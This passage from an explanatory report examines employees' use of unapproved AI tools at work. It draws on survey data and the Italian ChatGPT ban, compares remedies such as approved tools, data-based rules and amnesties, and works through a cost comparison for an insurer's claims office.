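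Italian developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, so they had less reason to evade the ban than staff whose employer prohibits all AI tools. In an office, fear of dismissal would reduce evasion and the lack of alternatives would increase it, so we don't know whether the Italian figures overstate or understate what would happen there.

Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so people may have got around the ban mainly on private devices and home connections. Similarly, the claims office's software could show no chatbot use while handlers entered claims into chatbots on their phones. In 1Password's North American sample, 43 per cent used AI apps for work on personal devices, though many may have had permission.

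### Is restriction the cause?

Even an accurate count of unapproved use couldn't show that restrictions cause it, because a restriction changes which tools count as unapproved. Suppose a firm allows public chatbots, 300 employees use them, and the firm then bans them. If 250 of those employees stop, the number using unapproved tools rises from zero to 50, even though the number using public chatbots falls from 300 to 50.

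Risky use can also lead to a ban. Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Anyone who compared Samsung with less strict companies that year might have wrongly concluded that its strict rules had led to the leaks.

In 1Password's survey, 27 per cent of workers had used unapproved AI applications, and 73 per cent said their employer encouraged them to use AI for some of their work. 1Password doesn't publish the overlap between these groups, so the figures don't show whether encouraged staff also used unapproved applications. The 27 per cent who weren't encouraged could in principle be the same people who used them. "Encouraged" is also a loose description, since only 30 per cent said they could experiment with AI on any task.

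In the study of 48,000 people, 70 per cent of employees who used AI for work used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools their employer provided. These total 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent used both. BlackFog found that 34 per cent of its respondents used free versions of tools that their company had approved. Some of these people may have had permission to use the free tools, but providing a tool doesn't stop everyone from using others.

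Restriction therefore can't be the whole explanation, and there are several other plausible causes:

- Some staff don't know the rules. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of one software organisation, 41 of 65 respondents knew of no AI policy, and another 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details.
- Staff may doubt that the rules apply to everyone. In PagerDuty's survey, 81 per cent believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders.
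- People bring habits from home. Among PagerDuty's respondents who used AI for their job, 89 per cent had first used it outside work.
- Many trust their own judgement more than the company's. In the same survey, 72 per cent thought they understood how to use AI in their job better than the team managing it did.

Senior staff may also set a poor example. BlackFog found that 69 per cent of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37 per cent of administrative staff. Handlers will probably cooperate less if an office tightens their rules while directors use whatever tools they like.

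The case that restriction causes hidden use is strongest where an employer forbids AI and offers no alternative. The interviews describe this, and BlackFog's figure of 63 per cent suggests that many other workers would feel justified in using unapproved tools under such a ban. A large employer could test the idea by giving a randomly chosen half of its teams an approved tool three months before the rest, and comparing how much each group uses outside tools.

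### Comparing the remedies

None of these surveys tested a remedy. They show what staff did and sometimes what they thought, which is weaker evidence than a measured change after an employer tried a remedy.

Providing an approved tool of similar quality has the best support, because it removes the reason many staff give for using other tools. If the office's tool accepts only ten pages, the handler with the 40-page report still has a reason to use her phone. Before buying a tool, the office could have 20 handlers do the same tasks with fictitious documents, both on that tool and on the chatbots they already use. But some staff use both public and employer-provided tools, which suggests that some outside use would continue.

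Quick approval deals with tools that the office didn't think of. 1Password asked 1,709 employees why they had downloaded apps without checking with IT. Most answers concerned convenience and productivity, and only 4 per cent said they didn't know they needed to ask. The question covered all kinds of apps, so the survey is indirect evidence about AI. Still, the results suggest that another reminder to ask permission would achieve little if staff still had to wait six weeks for an answer. The office could promise a reply within two days. Two days is too short for a proper security check, so quick approval should cover only work without customer information.

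Rules based on the type of data would allow harmless uses and focus enforcement on dangerous ones. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* contrasts a marketer who transcribes a public webinar with an engineer who pastes live company data into a consumer chatbot. Both may be using unapproved tools, but the marketer reveals almost nothing. Dangerous uses are also common. In PagerDuty's survey, 34 per cent had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 31 per cent had entered financial information or revealed confidential company documents or strategies.

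For the claims office, the rules could fit on one page:

| Material | Where staff may use AI |
|---|---|
| Public information, such as weather reports | Any tool |
| Internal documents with no customer details | Approved tools, including those with quick approval |
| Claims files and customers' letters | Only tools that have passed a full security check |
| A decision to refuse a claim or refer it for fraud | Only the claims system, at its permitted authority level |

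Such rules still require judgement. A handler may remove a customer's name from a letter but leave in an address that identifies them. The study of one software organisation shows that people can be unsure about their rules, but nobody there tested whether clearer rules changed what they did.

Letting staff disclose unapproved tools without punishment would help the office find out what they already use. In PagerDuty's survey, 39 per cent of respondents would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it wasn't allowed, and a third of those who used AI for work would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers. Their worry is realistic, since 48 per cent of those who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as a warning. These figures make an amnesty sensible, but they don't show how many people would come forward.

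An amnesty is better than a manager quietly ignoring the problem, because it helps the office find and correct mistakes. If a handler admits that she used a chatbot on 200 claims, the office can check those claims and contact any customers whose information she shared. The amnesty should have an end date, and it shouldn't cover anyone who sold customer data.

Blocking is the only one of these remedies with evidence from a natural experiment. The Italian ban appears to have reduced use but also led some people to look for a way around it. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* argues that a block without an alternative usually moves the activity elsewhere, but offers no before-and-after data. 1Password also advises against relying on blocking alone and recommends finding out what staff gain from a tool before directing them to a safer one. The advice is reasonable,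 though 1Password sells products for managing access.

The office could first provide a good tool, then block others on the computers that hold claims files. Handlers would have less reason to use other tools on their phones, and the block would keep carelessly pasted text from reaching an outside company.

### When a ban would be safer

Suppose the insurer that runs the claims office has 1,000 staff and is choosing between banning AI tools and approving one. Under the ban, 300 people secretly use outside tools and the other 700 use no AI. With an approved tool, 600 use only that tool, 50 still use outside ones and 350 use no AI. These numbers are invented.

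The approved tool also does some harm, and it attracts people who would never have used AI under the ban, so it would be a mistake to compare only the 300 with the 50. Suppose someone using an unapproved tool causes an average of £400 of harm a year through leaked data and bad decisions, and logging and review reduce this to £60 for someone using the approved one.

- Ban: 300 × £400 = £120,000 a year.
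- Approved tool: 50 × £400 + 600 × £60 = £56,000 a year.

The approved tool is safer with these figures, but changing any one of them far enough reverses the result:

| Assumption | Starting value | The ban is safer if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per user of the approved tool | £60 | Above about £167 |
| People using outside tools under the ban | 300 | Below 140 |
| People still using outside tools alongside the approved one | 50 | Above 210 |
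| Yearly chance of an extra £5 million breach at the approved supplier | 0% | Above about 1.3% |

The approved tool could do more harm if staff trusted it with work it does badly. At the placeholder cost of £3,000 for a false fraud referral, 22 extra false referrals a year would be enough to make the ban safer. The office makes about 15,000 referrals a year, so it could easily overlook 22. Approving a chatbot for summaries shouldn't give it any authority over referrals.

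Few staff use unapproved tools when their employer can enforce a ban. The number might be close to zero if they work on computers with no internet connection and leave their phones in lockers. A military headquarters can impose those conditions for its secret work, but an insurer whose claims handlers work from home two days a week can't.

The approved tool must replace outside tools, not just attract new users. With 600 people using it, at least 90 of the original 300 must stop using outside tools just to keep total harm at the level it was under the ban. If most of the 300 keep using their old chatbots alongside the new tool, the insurer has added a second source of harm without removing the first.

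Because the approved tool puts many people's work in one place, a leak at its supplier could expose the work of 600 employees. Under the ban, a leak at one chatbot company might expose what 80 employees typed. The insurer can reduce this risk by having the supplier delete files after a few days, but staff would then have fewer records to search when correcting a mistake.

These totals include only harm, not the time that AI saves or the cost of licences, so the safer choice may not be the better one overall.

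If the insurer asks staff directly whether they use outside tools, those who are hiding it may lie. It could instead ask everybody to toss a coin in private, then answer yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A yes therefore doesn't reveal whether a particular person broke the rules. If 650 of the 1,000 staff answer yes, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 150 come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that 30 per cent of staff use outside tools. The true figure would probably lie between 24 and 36 per cent, as long as people followed the instructions. Even 24 per cent would be 240 users, well above the 140 at which the ban would become the safer choice if the other assumptions were unchanged.
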